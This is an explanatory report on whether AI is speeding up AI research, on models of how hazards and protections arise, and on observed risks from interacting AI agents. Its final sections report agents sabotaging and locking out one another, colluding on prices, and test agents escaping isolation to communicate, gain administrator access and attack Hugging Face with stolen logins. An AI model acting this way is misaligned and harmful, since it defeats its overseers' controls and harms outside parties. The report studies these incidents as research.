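The first, r, is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power a model needs to reach a given ability) divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. The last, k, is the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7, and it is about 6.5 in Epoch's data. The product r × u × k therefore exceeds 1 only if u, the increase in research effort from one more index point, is above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

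There is almost no direct evidence on u itself. Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. By the end, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. Research effort would also rise by less than staff productivity, because it depends on computing power too.

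The conclusion depends on the other estimates. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year instead of threefold. That would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, which is less than the 9% they calculated. If the true gain in productivity was only twofold, each point added about 4%, and the loop was too weak at either rate of efficiency improvement. A separate survey supports the twofold figure. Technical workers told METR (2026) that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, up from a factor of 1.3 a year earlier, and METR suspects that even these answers are too high.

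A loop too weak to sustain acceleration can still make progress faster. Let s be r × u × k. If s stays constant below 1 while staff and computing power grow at steady rates, the equations imply that capabilities eventually improve 1/(1−s) times as fast as they would without the loop, so an s of 0.5 would double the pace. With u at 9%, s is about 0.56, so METR's finding is compatible with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues. In that case, growth would stay exponential at the higher rate.

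But the pace becomes more sensitive to s as s approaches 1. At s = 0.8, progress would be five times as fast as without the loop, and above s = 1 it would keep accelerating. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model and reaches the related conclusion that rapid progress can occur without a self-amplifying loop, and that such a loop can begin before anyone notices an acceleration. The pace of progress alone therefore can't show whether the threshold has been crossed.

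Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which was hardly useful for research. When Anthropic compared research decisions made by AI and by human researchers, Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth also means research effort may now be rising faster than threefold a year, which would lower r and make the threshold harder to reach.

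Acceleration could also fade after a "growth spurt" if AI improves only some parts of the process. If two steps in training a model use equal computing power, removing one entirely only doubles efficiency. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. In a note on the paper, two of its authors at METR (2026) write that they don't find the evidence for any such limit overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

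### The disagreement over what comes next

Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the formula above, that means s is between 0.1 and 0.2 and the pace is only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast as without the loop. METR published its higher estimate after he wrote. If AI caused about 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, s would be about 0.4, so the loop would need to be about 2.5 times stronger. Naam's estimate could still be right if the earlier pace was unusually slow or if METR has overestimated the role of AI.

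Naam's other evidence comes from research tasks inside OpenAI. Without human help, its models completed 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate fell to 80% for tasks of about 15 minutes, and July's results were similar to the average for the first seven months of the year. Extrapolating from Epoch's index suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol should achieve the same 80% on four-hour tasks, which are 16 times as long. Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ, but the gap is a good reason not to treat benchmark results as a measure of independent research. If each step of a ten-step project succeeds 86% of the time and nobody corrects mistakes, the whole project succeeds only 22% of the time.

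Those who expect faster change put more weight on the direction of the trend. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a September essay that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which was his first reason for asking the industry to slow down. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. According to Infobae, METR saw no significant shortage of algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion because its view changed several times during the assessment.

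Some well-informed forecasters had also expected a smaller speedup. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But Cotra's extrapolation assumes that the acceleration compounds, which a single increase in slope doesn't establish. Even Mowshowitz, who expects very fast progress, writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the chance of a superintelligence able to fully automate AI research in 2027 is below 50%.

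Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes a position between the two. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much. He also cites METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

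### More code than products

The gap between activity and output is easier to see in ordinary software. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues put the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) at 2.09 times the baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

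| Measure | Change | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code per engineer per day at Anthropic | about 8× | Anthropic |
| Productivity of Anthropic staff, by their own estimate | about 4× | Anthropic |
| Pace of improvement on Anthropic's index | 1.9× | METR |
| Pull requests | 2.09× | He and colleagues |
| Coding activity | up to 2.8× | Demirer and colleagues |
| Software releases | 1.3× | Demirer and colleagues |

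The figures cover different periods and groups, so comparisons between them are rough. Still, in both Anthropic's and Demirer and colleagues' figures, the increase is smaller for measures closer to a finished result. If coding activity rose by the full 180%, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the additional work may have improved the releases, which a count of releases would not measure.

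Counts of code changes are a particularly poor measure of innovation. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes 2.6 million public commits a week on the code-sharing site GitHub, or 4.5% of the total. A commit is any saved change, so a corrected typo counts as much as a new algorithm.

One reason for the gap is that people have to review code before a company can use it. The Next Web reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude wrote most of the code. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, the team can complete about 1.8 times as many projects. Even if coding took no time, the team could complete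 only twice as many.

Kwa applies this reasoning to Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code. If the other half of the work were a strict bottleneck, the amount of code could at most double, because extra code would be useless without that other work. The eightfold increase therefore suggests that AI has also sped up some of the other work, or that engineers now produce more code for each useful result.

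Testing is another bottleneck. METR studied an open contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder reports that each 1% gain took people roughly 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. Six AI models worked independently to improve an already highly optimised program and made only small contributions. An agent that writes code faster can try more ideas, but each idea still needs a training run to show whether it works, much as each new combination in Weitzman's model needs a test.

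A working product changes little until people adopt it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Firms may need years to reorganise their work around a new tool, so these answers don't rule out much larger effects later.

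### More agents, better agents and more contact

None of these figures isolates the effect of interaction. OpenAI's 100-fold increase is in the computing power that goes to coding models, and Anthropic's 30,000 is the number of agents running at once. Neither measures how often one agent uses another's findings. Anthropic's count would be the same whether each agent worked on a separate request from a different engineer or all of them shared a log of results.

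The agents also became more capable over the same period. Anthropic trained several new models in 2026, and a better model could speed up research even if the number of agents and the contact among them stayed the same. Some of the contact also goes through people, and these statistics don't record when an engineer reads one agent's result and passes it to another agent.

A matched comparison inside a laboratory could separate these effects. Cunningham and colleagues propose a related experiment in which companies would give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power to measure how well one can replace the other. The experiment could also measure the effect of contact if companies switched a shared record of findings on or off at random.

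## Models of how quickly hazards and protections arise

Some innovations create hazards, which are new ways to cause serious harm, by accident or on purpose. If innovation speeds up, hazards will probably appear faster too. The danger would depend on the protection lag, the time between when a hazard appears and when working protection against it exists. A hazard is "open" during this lag.

### A backlog of open hazards

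In the simplest model, a fixed share of innovations creates hazards, and each hazard stays open for the same length of time. Then

open hazards = innovations per year × hazardous share × protection lag in years

If 100 innovations appear each year, 2% of them are hazardous, and protection arrives three years after each hazard, then two new hazards appear each year and six lack protection at any time.

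If the arrival rate changes, the open hazards are simply those that appeared within the last three years. All the cases in this table start from two new hazards a year:

| New hazards per year | Protection lag | Open after 5 years | Open after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 2 | 3 years | 6 | 6 |
| Rise by 2 each year | 3 years | 27 | 57 |
| Double each year | 3 years | 81 | about 2,600 |
| Double each year | Halves each year | about 6 | about 6 |

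In the first row, the stock of innovations grows linearly. In the last two, it grows exponentially and very fast. The backlog in the last row still stays small because the lag shrinks as fast as arrivals grow. By year five, 64 hazards appear there each year, and each stays open for about 34 days. By year ten, protection has to arrive within about a day.

The danger therefore depends on both how quickly hazards arrive and how long protections lag behind them. If hazards arrived 2% faster each year and the lag shrank by about 2% a year, the backlog would not grow, even though innovation was growing exponentially. Even a constant flow of hazards becomes more dangerous if the lag gets longer.

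A larger backlog can leave the total risk unchanged. Suppose that 10,000 innovations create 200 hazards, and that each open hazard has a 0.01% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If each stays open for three years, the chance of a catastrophe is about 6%, whether the innovations take a century or a decade. In the faster case, 60 hazards are open at once instead of 6, but for about a tenth of the time. The pace changes the total risk only if it also changes something else, such as the lag.

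Faster innovation could lengthen or shorten the lag between a hazard's arrival and protection against it. If people can protect against only three hazards a year, they can keep up when two new ones arrive each year. If four arrive, the backlog grows by one every year, protection against each new hazard takes longer to arrive, and total risk rises. But if the same innovations give people better tools for building protections, the lag shortens and total risk falls.

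### Assumptions that could fail

The share of innovations that are hazardous may not stay fixed, because how hazardous an innovation is depends on the protections that already exist. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives the example of long-range nuclear missiles, which are less dangerous if an effective missile shield comes first. Likewise, a pathogen that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is already immune. The order of innovations therefore matters as well as their number, and early protections can keep later innovations from becoming hazards.

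Hazards may also come from combining technologies that are harmless on their own. If a fixed share of pairs is hazardous, doubling the number of technologies roughly quadruples the hazardous pairs. Somebody still has to find those pairs, as in Weitzman's model of research, but AI agents that speed up testing for useful combinations could speed up this search too.

The model counts all hazards equally, but eighty open hazards that could each kill a hundred people are less dangerous than one that could kill a billion. A shrinking backlog is therefore little reassurance if the worst hazards remain.

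The model is too pessimistic because some protections work against many hazards at once. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats safety research at an AI company as building a stock of knowledge that lowers the risk from every later AI model. In one numerical scenario, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the risk every 2.9 months. That figure is fitted to forecasters' judgements, not to measurements.

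Other protections need laws, factories or clinical trials, and more computing power may do little to speed these up. Suppose that the three-year lag is two years of research and one year of trials and legislation. If AI makes all research ten times as fast, the lag falls to 1.2 years, but 20 hazards appear each year instead of two. The backlog grows from 6 hazards to 24, even though research on protection sped up as much as research that creates hazards.

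### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Some hazards might never go away. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

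Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what almost everyone opposes, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade.

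He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | Source of the danger | Bostrom's imagined example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain from using destructive technology | Whichever side launches its nuclear missiles first survives |
| 2b | Many actors gain from doing slight damage that adds up | Greenhouse gases warm the planet by 15–20°C |
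| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk that nobody intended | A physics experiment turns the Earth into a strange form of matter |

For a type 1 vulnerability, ease of use and destructiveness can make up for each other. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

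Type 0 illustrates that a hazard can be open before anyone notices it. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. When a hazard is hidden, part of the protection lag passes before work on protection begins.

Bostrom's vulnerabilities open and close much like hazards in the backlog model. One opens when someone discovers the dangerous technology and closes when protection becomes affordable. If protection is impossible, the lag between discovery and protection is infinite, and slower innovation can only postpone the danger. Bostrom doubts that people could stop technological development altogether, and thinks doing so would itself be a catastrophe. He therefore looks mainly to much stronger policing and global governance, although the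 constant surveillance this might require could help a dictatorship keep power.

He calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

One objection is that the urn makes disaster look more inevitable than it is. A commenter in the forum discussion *The vulnerable world hypothesis Nick Bostrom's new paper* writes that the picture suggests anyone who keeps drawing will eventually find a black ball, but acknowledges that Bostrom doesn't say this. That would be true if the urn contains a black ball and the chance of drawing it never becomes negligible. If the risk is 1% every year, for example, the chance of surviving a century is 37% and keeps falling towards zero after that. But if the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the chance of surviving for ever is about 82%.

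Nielsen's point about missile shields strengthens this objection. The danger of a real technology depends on what people have already invented, whereas each ball in an urn has a fixed colour. Nielsen also thinks there may be dangers that almost no defence could stop, such as a cheap recipe for creating a large black hole on Earth, which he considers logically possible but implausible. If any such technology is feasible, changing the order of invention would help little.

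The hypothesis is also hard to test. Nielsen expects people to discover "recipes for ruin" eventually, meaning cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage, but he admits that he doesn't argue for this in detail. Anyone who knew of a convincing example would have good reason not to publish it, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. The same secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the case for it.

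### A century of progress in a decade

The urn model doesn't specify how quickly draws happen, but their speed matters if people need time to respond. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI is likely to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years.

The argument starts from the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year worldwide, while the cognitive labour of AI systems, according to the summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, grows more than twentyfold a year. While AI does little of the research, its growth hardly affects the total. But if AI did 1% as much research as people, twentyfold annual growth would raise that to 20% after one year, four times as much as people after two years and 80 times as much after three.

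This growth comes partly from the computing power in notable training runs, which has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and from algorithmic efficiency, which has roughly tripled each year. Anthropic informally estimates that improvements after training add roughly another factor of three. According to the announcement of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, a century of progress in a decade is likely even if AI doesn't improve itself and computing power soon stops growing.

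That condition is hard to meet. If research also needs experiments or human judgement, 80 times the cognitive labour could produce far less than 80 times the progress, as Whitfill and Wu, and also Tadepalli, argue. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect progress to speed up less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic was about twofold and concerned AI models, far from a tenfold acceleration across all technology.

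To illustrate such a pace, they imagine the events from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

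If everything sped up equally, including people's thinking, the same events would happen sooner. The danger arises because some things don't speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this mismatch to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Institutions have fixed schedules too. The FDA, the American drug regulator, must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance. A key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. In the backlog model, if ten times as many hazards arise and the lag stays the same, there are 60 open hazards instead of 6.

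AI advisers could speed up some decisions, and many hazards also need slow laboratory work or factories before anyone can use them, so it is uncertain whether hazards or protections would gain more from cheap cognitive labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that faster progress would give people less time to prepare for its problems as they arise, but not that it would be worse overall.

### How faster growth could lower total risk

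Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that slowing technological development usually makes an existential catastrophe more likely in the long run. They use "existential catastrophe" to mean human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. They start from the possibility that existing technology is already dangerous, in which case each year spent at the current level of technology adds risk.

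In their basic model, the yearly risk δ depends only on the level of technology, A. The total risk over all time is

X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

and the chance that civilisation survives is e^(−X). The integral multiplies the yearly risk at each level of technology by the time spent there, and adds up the results. For example, a stretch of development that carries a risk of 0.1% a year and takes a century adds 0.1 to X. At twice the speed it takes 50 years and adds only 0.05.

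In this model, acceleration never increases the total risk, and reduces it if it is finite. If the total is infinite, catastrophe is certain without acceleration. A temporary acceleration doesn't change that, but a permanent one may make survival possible. Stopping development makes catastrophe certain, because the yearly risk then stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a shock that returned the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might fall at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

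The result holds only if everything that affects risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that it can fail when safety measures improve with time, however fast technology develops. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to A/(1+t)², where t is time and dividing by (1+t)² represents the improving safety measures. If A grows as (1+t)^0.5, the total risk is finite. If A grows as (1+t)^1.5, the total risk is infinite, so the acceleration has made a catastrophe certain. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about this asymmetry, in which technology accelerates but safety measures do not.

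### Safety as a luxury

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main reply is that richer societies are willing to pay more for safety measures, so these measures don't follow a fixed schedule. When people are poor, they value additional consumption enough to accept some risk for it. As they get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. The yearly risk can therefore rise and then fall as technology advances, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

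The model has a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. If x is the share of possible consumption that society keeps, the yearly risk is proportional to

A^α x^β

The exponent α measures how much new technology raises the risk, and β measures how much society can reduce it by consuming less. The parameter γ measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value as people get richer. Faster growth lowers total risk because society spends less time at each dangerous level and because the prospect of a richer future gives people more reason to protect themselves now.

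The argument depends on several conditions:

| Condition | If it fails |
|---|---|
| β is above α, so society can reduce risk without reducing its current consumption | Catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero |
| γ is above 1 | Risk doesn't fall fast enough for survival |
| Policy balances consumption against safety reasonably well | Faster growth may bring less benefit, or raise total risk |
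| Risk comes from having dangerous technology, not from developing it | The effect of faster growth can go either way |

The sharp increase in research spending on alternative energy may be an example of such a shift towards safety, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). But one example from climate policy doesn't show that governments respond as well to other dangers.

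In the simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year, and the present risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year. The risk peaks about 25 years from now, and civilisation has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. A sudden leap equal to ten years of technological progress raises that chance only slightly, by about 0.7 percentage points. The researchers chose some of the values partly to make the curve easy to read.

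In the simulation, society also gives up a rising share of its possible consumption for safety. With these values, the formulas imply that possible consumption grows by 2% a year, while actual consumption eventually grows by only 0.8%. Even so, the yearly risk eventually falls by just 0.4% a year, so halving it takes about 170 years. In a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's first version of the idea, a participant asked why many of its graphs span centuries when discussions of AI risk usually consider the next 20 to 100 years. The same objection applies to this simulation.

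Carl Shulman raised a more basic objection in the same thread, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. Countries may spend on dangerous technology because they fear a rival will gain an advantage, and even rich countries can have this fear. If rivalry is the main reason for taking risks, more wealth does not by itself make policy safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's caveat about policy failures covers this case, but they leave open how severe such failures are in practice.

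The philosopher David Thorstad objected that the earlier model made consumption the source of risk, although the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology growth. The forum *Summary* of his paper adds that, without the link to consumption, the model gives no strong reason to expect risk to fall. The 2024 model makes risk depend directly on technology, and its authors believe this answers the criticism. Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) also identified a case in which nothing helps. In that case, risk rises too steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish too quickly.

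### Risk from the act of discovery

Some dangers come from developing a technology for the first time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, and they let the yearly risk depend on the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Suppose that progress becomes twice as fast, so that society passes through a given range of technology in half the time:

| ζ | Yearly risk | Total risk over the same range |
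|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | 0.7 times as high |
| 1 | 2 times as high | Unchanged |
| 2 | 4 times as high | 2 times as high |

The backlog model with a fixed lag behaves like the middle row, because twice as many hazards are open for half as long. If defenders become overloaded, the result is closer to the last row.

A good policy response makes it more likely that acceleration reduces this risk too. Once society is making sacrifices for safety, the threshold for ζ rises from 1 to 1 + β/(γ−1), which is 5 with the values in the simulation. But this assumes that one protective measure can cover many developments. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works this way, but laboratory safety equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that other plausible models might give a less favourable result.

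In the abstract of the revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) are more guarded about speed. They write that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Faster growth brings more consumption and less risk up to that rate, but beyond it, more consumption comes with more risk. An argument against stagnation therefore does not necessarily support compressing a century of growth into a decade.

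### When stopping is safe

Charles Jones, whose growth equation appeared earlier, reaches a more cautious conclusion about AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He asks how long a society should use an AI technology that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% or 2% chance each year of ending humanity. He stresses that he made up these risk figures to illustrate the choice.

A year of life in the United States is worth about six times yearly consumption per person. In his model, society should continue as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk is higher than this ratio. With a 2% risk, 10 divided by 2 is 5, so society should stop immediately. With a 1% risk the result is 10, so it should continue until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. How long that takes depends on γ:

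| γ | Years of AI growth | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

When γ is above 1, even infinite consumption gives people only limited wellbeing, so explosive growth can't justify a large risk of extinction. Jones finds an important exception if AI also helps people live longer, because longer lives are directly comparable to the lives at risk and their value doesn't fall the way the value of additional consumption does.

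A high γ therefore supports caution in Jones's model and makes survival possible in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. The difference comes mainly from what happens when development stops. In Jones's model the danger ends, so a society that values safety gives up further growth. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, existing technology stays dangerous, so society needs more growth before it will pay for protection. The papers also differ in aim, since Jones weighs risk against prosperity while Trammell and Aschenbrenner look for the path with the least risk.

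Gan distinguishes two risks that AI could create. The risk of having a given model in use adds up month by month, while the risk of developing a more capable one depends on how far the technology advances. Slowing down prolongs exposure to the first risk and leaves the second unchanged, so it raises total risk unless people use the extra time to build protection. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

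## Observed hazards from interacting AI agents and faster discovery

Interaction among AI agents can speed up the discovery of dangerous things and cause failures that do not occur when each agent works alone. The best evidence on discovery comes from computer security, where researchers can count the flaws that agents find in programs. Such flaws can let an intruder steal data or take control of a computer.

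### Finding flaws in software

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* cites an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), in which coordinating agents found more flaws than independent ones. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and the same instruction to look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. In the comparison group, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code. Both groups used the model Claude Mythos Preview.

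| | Coordinating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Same, counting only flaws in the assigned code | about 5 | 3.2 |

The comparison was not matched, because the coordinating agents used four times as many tokens and could search wherever they liked. About half of their finds lay outside the code that the independent agents had to search. Within that code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. The figure of about 5 probably understates the coordinating agents' efficiency there, because it includes the tokens they spent elsewhere. But a lone agent might also have gained from choosing where to search, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from communication.

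The total number of flaws the coordinating agents found grew roughly linearly with the number of tokens they used, even though they built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw as they went.

The two searches had only 12 flaws in common, so the coordinating agents missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two samples, and the same method gives a rough idea of how many flaws remained. If the coordinating agents found about 133 flaws in the assigned code, that code would have contained about 21 × 133/12, or 230, of which the two searches together found about 140. The true number is higher if both groups tended to find the same easy flaws, which is likely for copies of one model.

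The choice of model also made a large difference. A coordinating group that used Claude Opus 4.8 instead found only 41 flaws. Better models could therefore explain much of the recent increase in discovery, even if contact among agents had not increased.

### Attack skills and the speed of repair

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how quickly these skills improve. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of security tasks that AI models can complete 80% of the time, a stricter version of METR's time horizon. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months, which is 2.8-fold growth a year. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, or 5.9-fold growth a year.

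Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. AISI's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there would take about five doublings, or nearly two years at 4.7 months each. But Mythos Preview, released less than a year after Sonnet 4.5, completed all of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

However, there are only six tasks of that length, and few have completion times from real experts. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models belong to a new, faster trend. Leaving out any single earlier model changes the 4.7-month estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, so its results understate what the models can do with more computation.

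In a broader test, Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. The test networks are small and have no active defenders, and the model starts with access to them, so success there doesn't mean it could break into a well-defended company.

The same skills help people who repair software. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. But someone still has to confirm each flaw, write a fix and get users to install it. The coordinating agents found an average of nearly 18 flaws per project, which would take maintainers about four months to fix at one a week.

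The results of Anthropic's and AISI's experiments are good evidence that discovery is getting faster. But neither experiment measures how long such repairs take or how soon attackers exploit a flaw after its disclosure, so the results can't show whether the protection lag is shrinking at the same rate. If the number of newly found flaws grew as fast as AISI's task length, 5.9-fold a year, the lag would have to fall to about a sixth of its length every year to keep the backlog from growing. This only illustrates the scale of the problem, because task length is not a count of flaws.

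### How group size changes what a group chooses

Interaction between agents can also cause failures, even without any new discovery. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a simple naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last few rounds. The group nearly always settles on one word, although nobody tells it to.

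To simulate large groups with less computation, Flint and colleagues first measured how likely each of four language models was to pick each word, given each possible memory. They then ran the game with these probabilities instead of live models. Tests with live models gave closely matching results.

The word pairs were socially sensitive ones, such as "her" and "his". In groups of 24, interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways:

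- It made an existing preference stronger, as with "American" and "Mexican".
- It created a preference where agents had started out neutral, as with "White" and "African".
- It reversed a preference. Agents that initially favoured "straight" over "gay" usually settled on "gay".

The direction also depended on the model. Two models settled on "her" and the other two on "his", although all four had almost the same initial preferences.

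Larger groups were more predictable. As the number of GPT-4o agents grew, the share of groups that settled on "African" rather than "White" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and finally 100%. In small groups, whichever word is popular early on tends to win, and chance largely decides which one that is. In large groups these chance effects average out, leaving the systematic pull that comes from how the model responds to its memory. For very large groups, Flint and colleagues describe this pull by

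dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

where x_k is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and P_k(i, j) is the chance that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting one with memory j. The equation has no random term, so the same starting point always leads to the same outcome.

The group size at which outcomes become certain ranged from two agents for one model and word pair to about 10,000 for another. One reversal appeared only in groups of six or more, so a test with five or fewer agents would have missed it.

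The game is very simple, with two words and identical agents, and a shared preference for one word isn't dangerous by itself. The experiment is best read as a warning about testing, since a developer can't assume that a group of agents will have the same preferences as its members do individually.

### Failures among stronger agents

Anthropic found more practical examples with newer models. In one experiment, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had information the others lacked that pointed to the right one. A single agent given all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17–36%. The groups had the same facts between them as the single agent, so this is strong evidence that the failure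 came from how they shared and weighed information.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same decision at the same moment. When 30 agents began building a game together, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. This was a minor nuisance, but the same tendency can overload a shared system. In another experiment, agents competing for limited computing capacity submitted 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

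Interaction can also help agents work against other people's interests. When agents acting as competing sellers had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices by watching the public listings.

Agents with conflicting instructions can sabotage each other. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Most runs with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended with one agent locking the others out or with no resolution. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

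Better models therefore reduce some of these failures, but the most capable models often locked the others out before making peace. Anthropic warns that such models can take forceful action more quickly.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to use a specified flaw to break into a program. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Roughly 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

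*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

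| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents communicate through a shared software store |
| 26 June | An agent gains administrator access to the store |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use causes an outage, and OpenAI replaces the store |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards |
| 10 July | An agent finds login details for Hugging Face and shares them |
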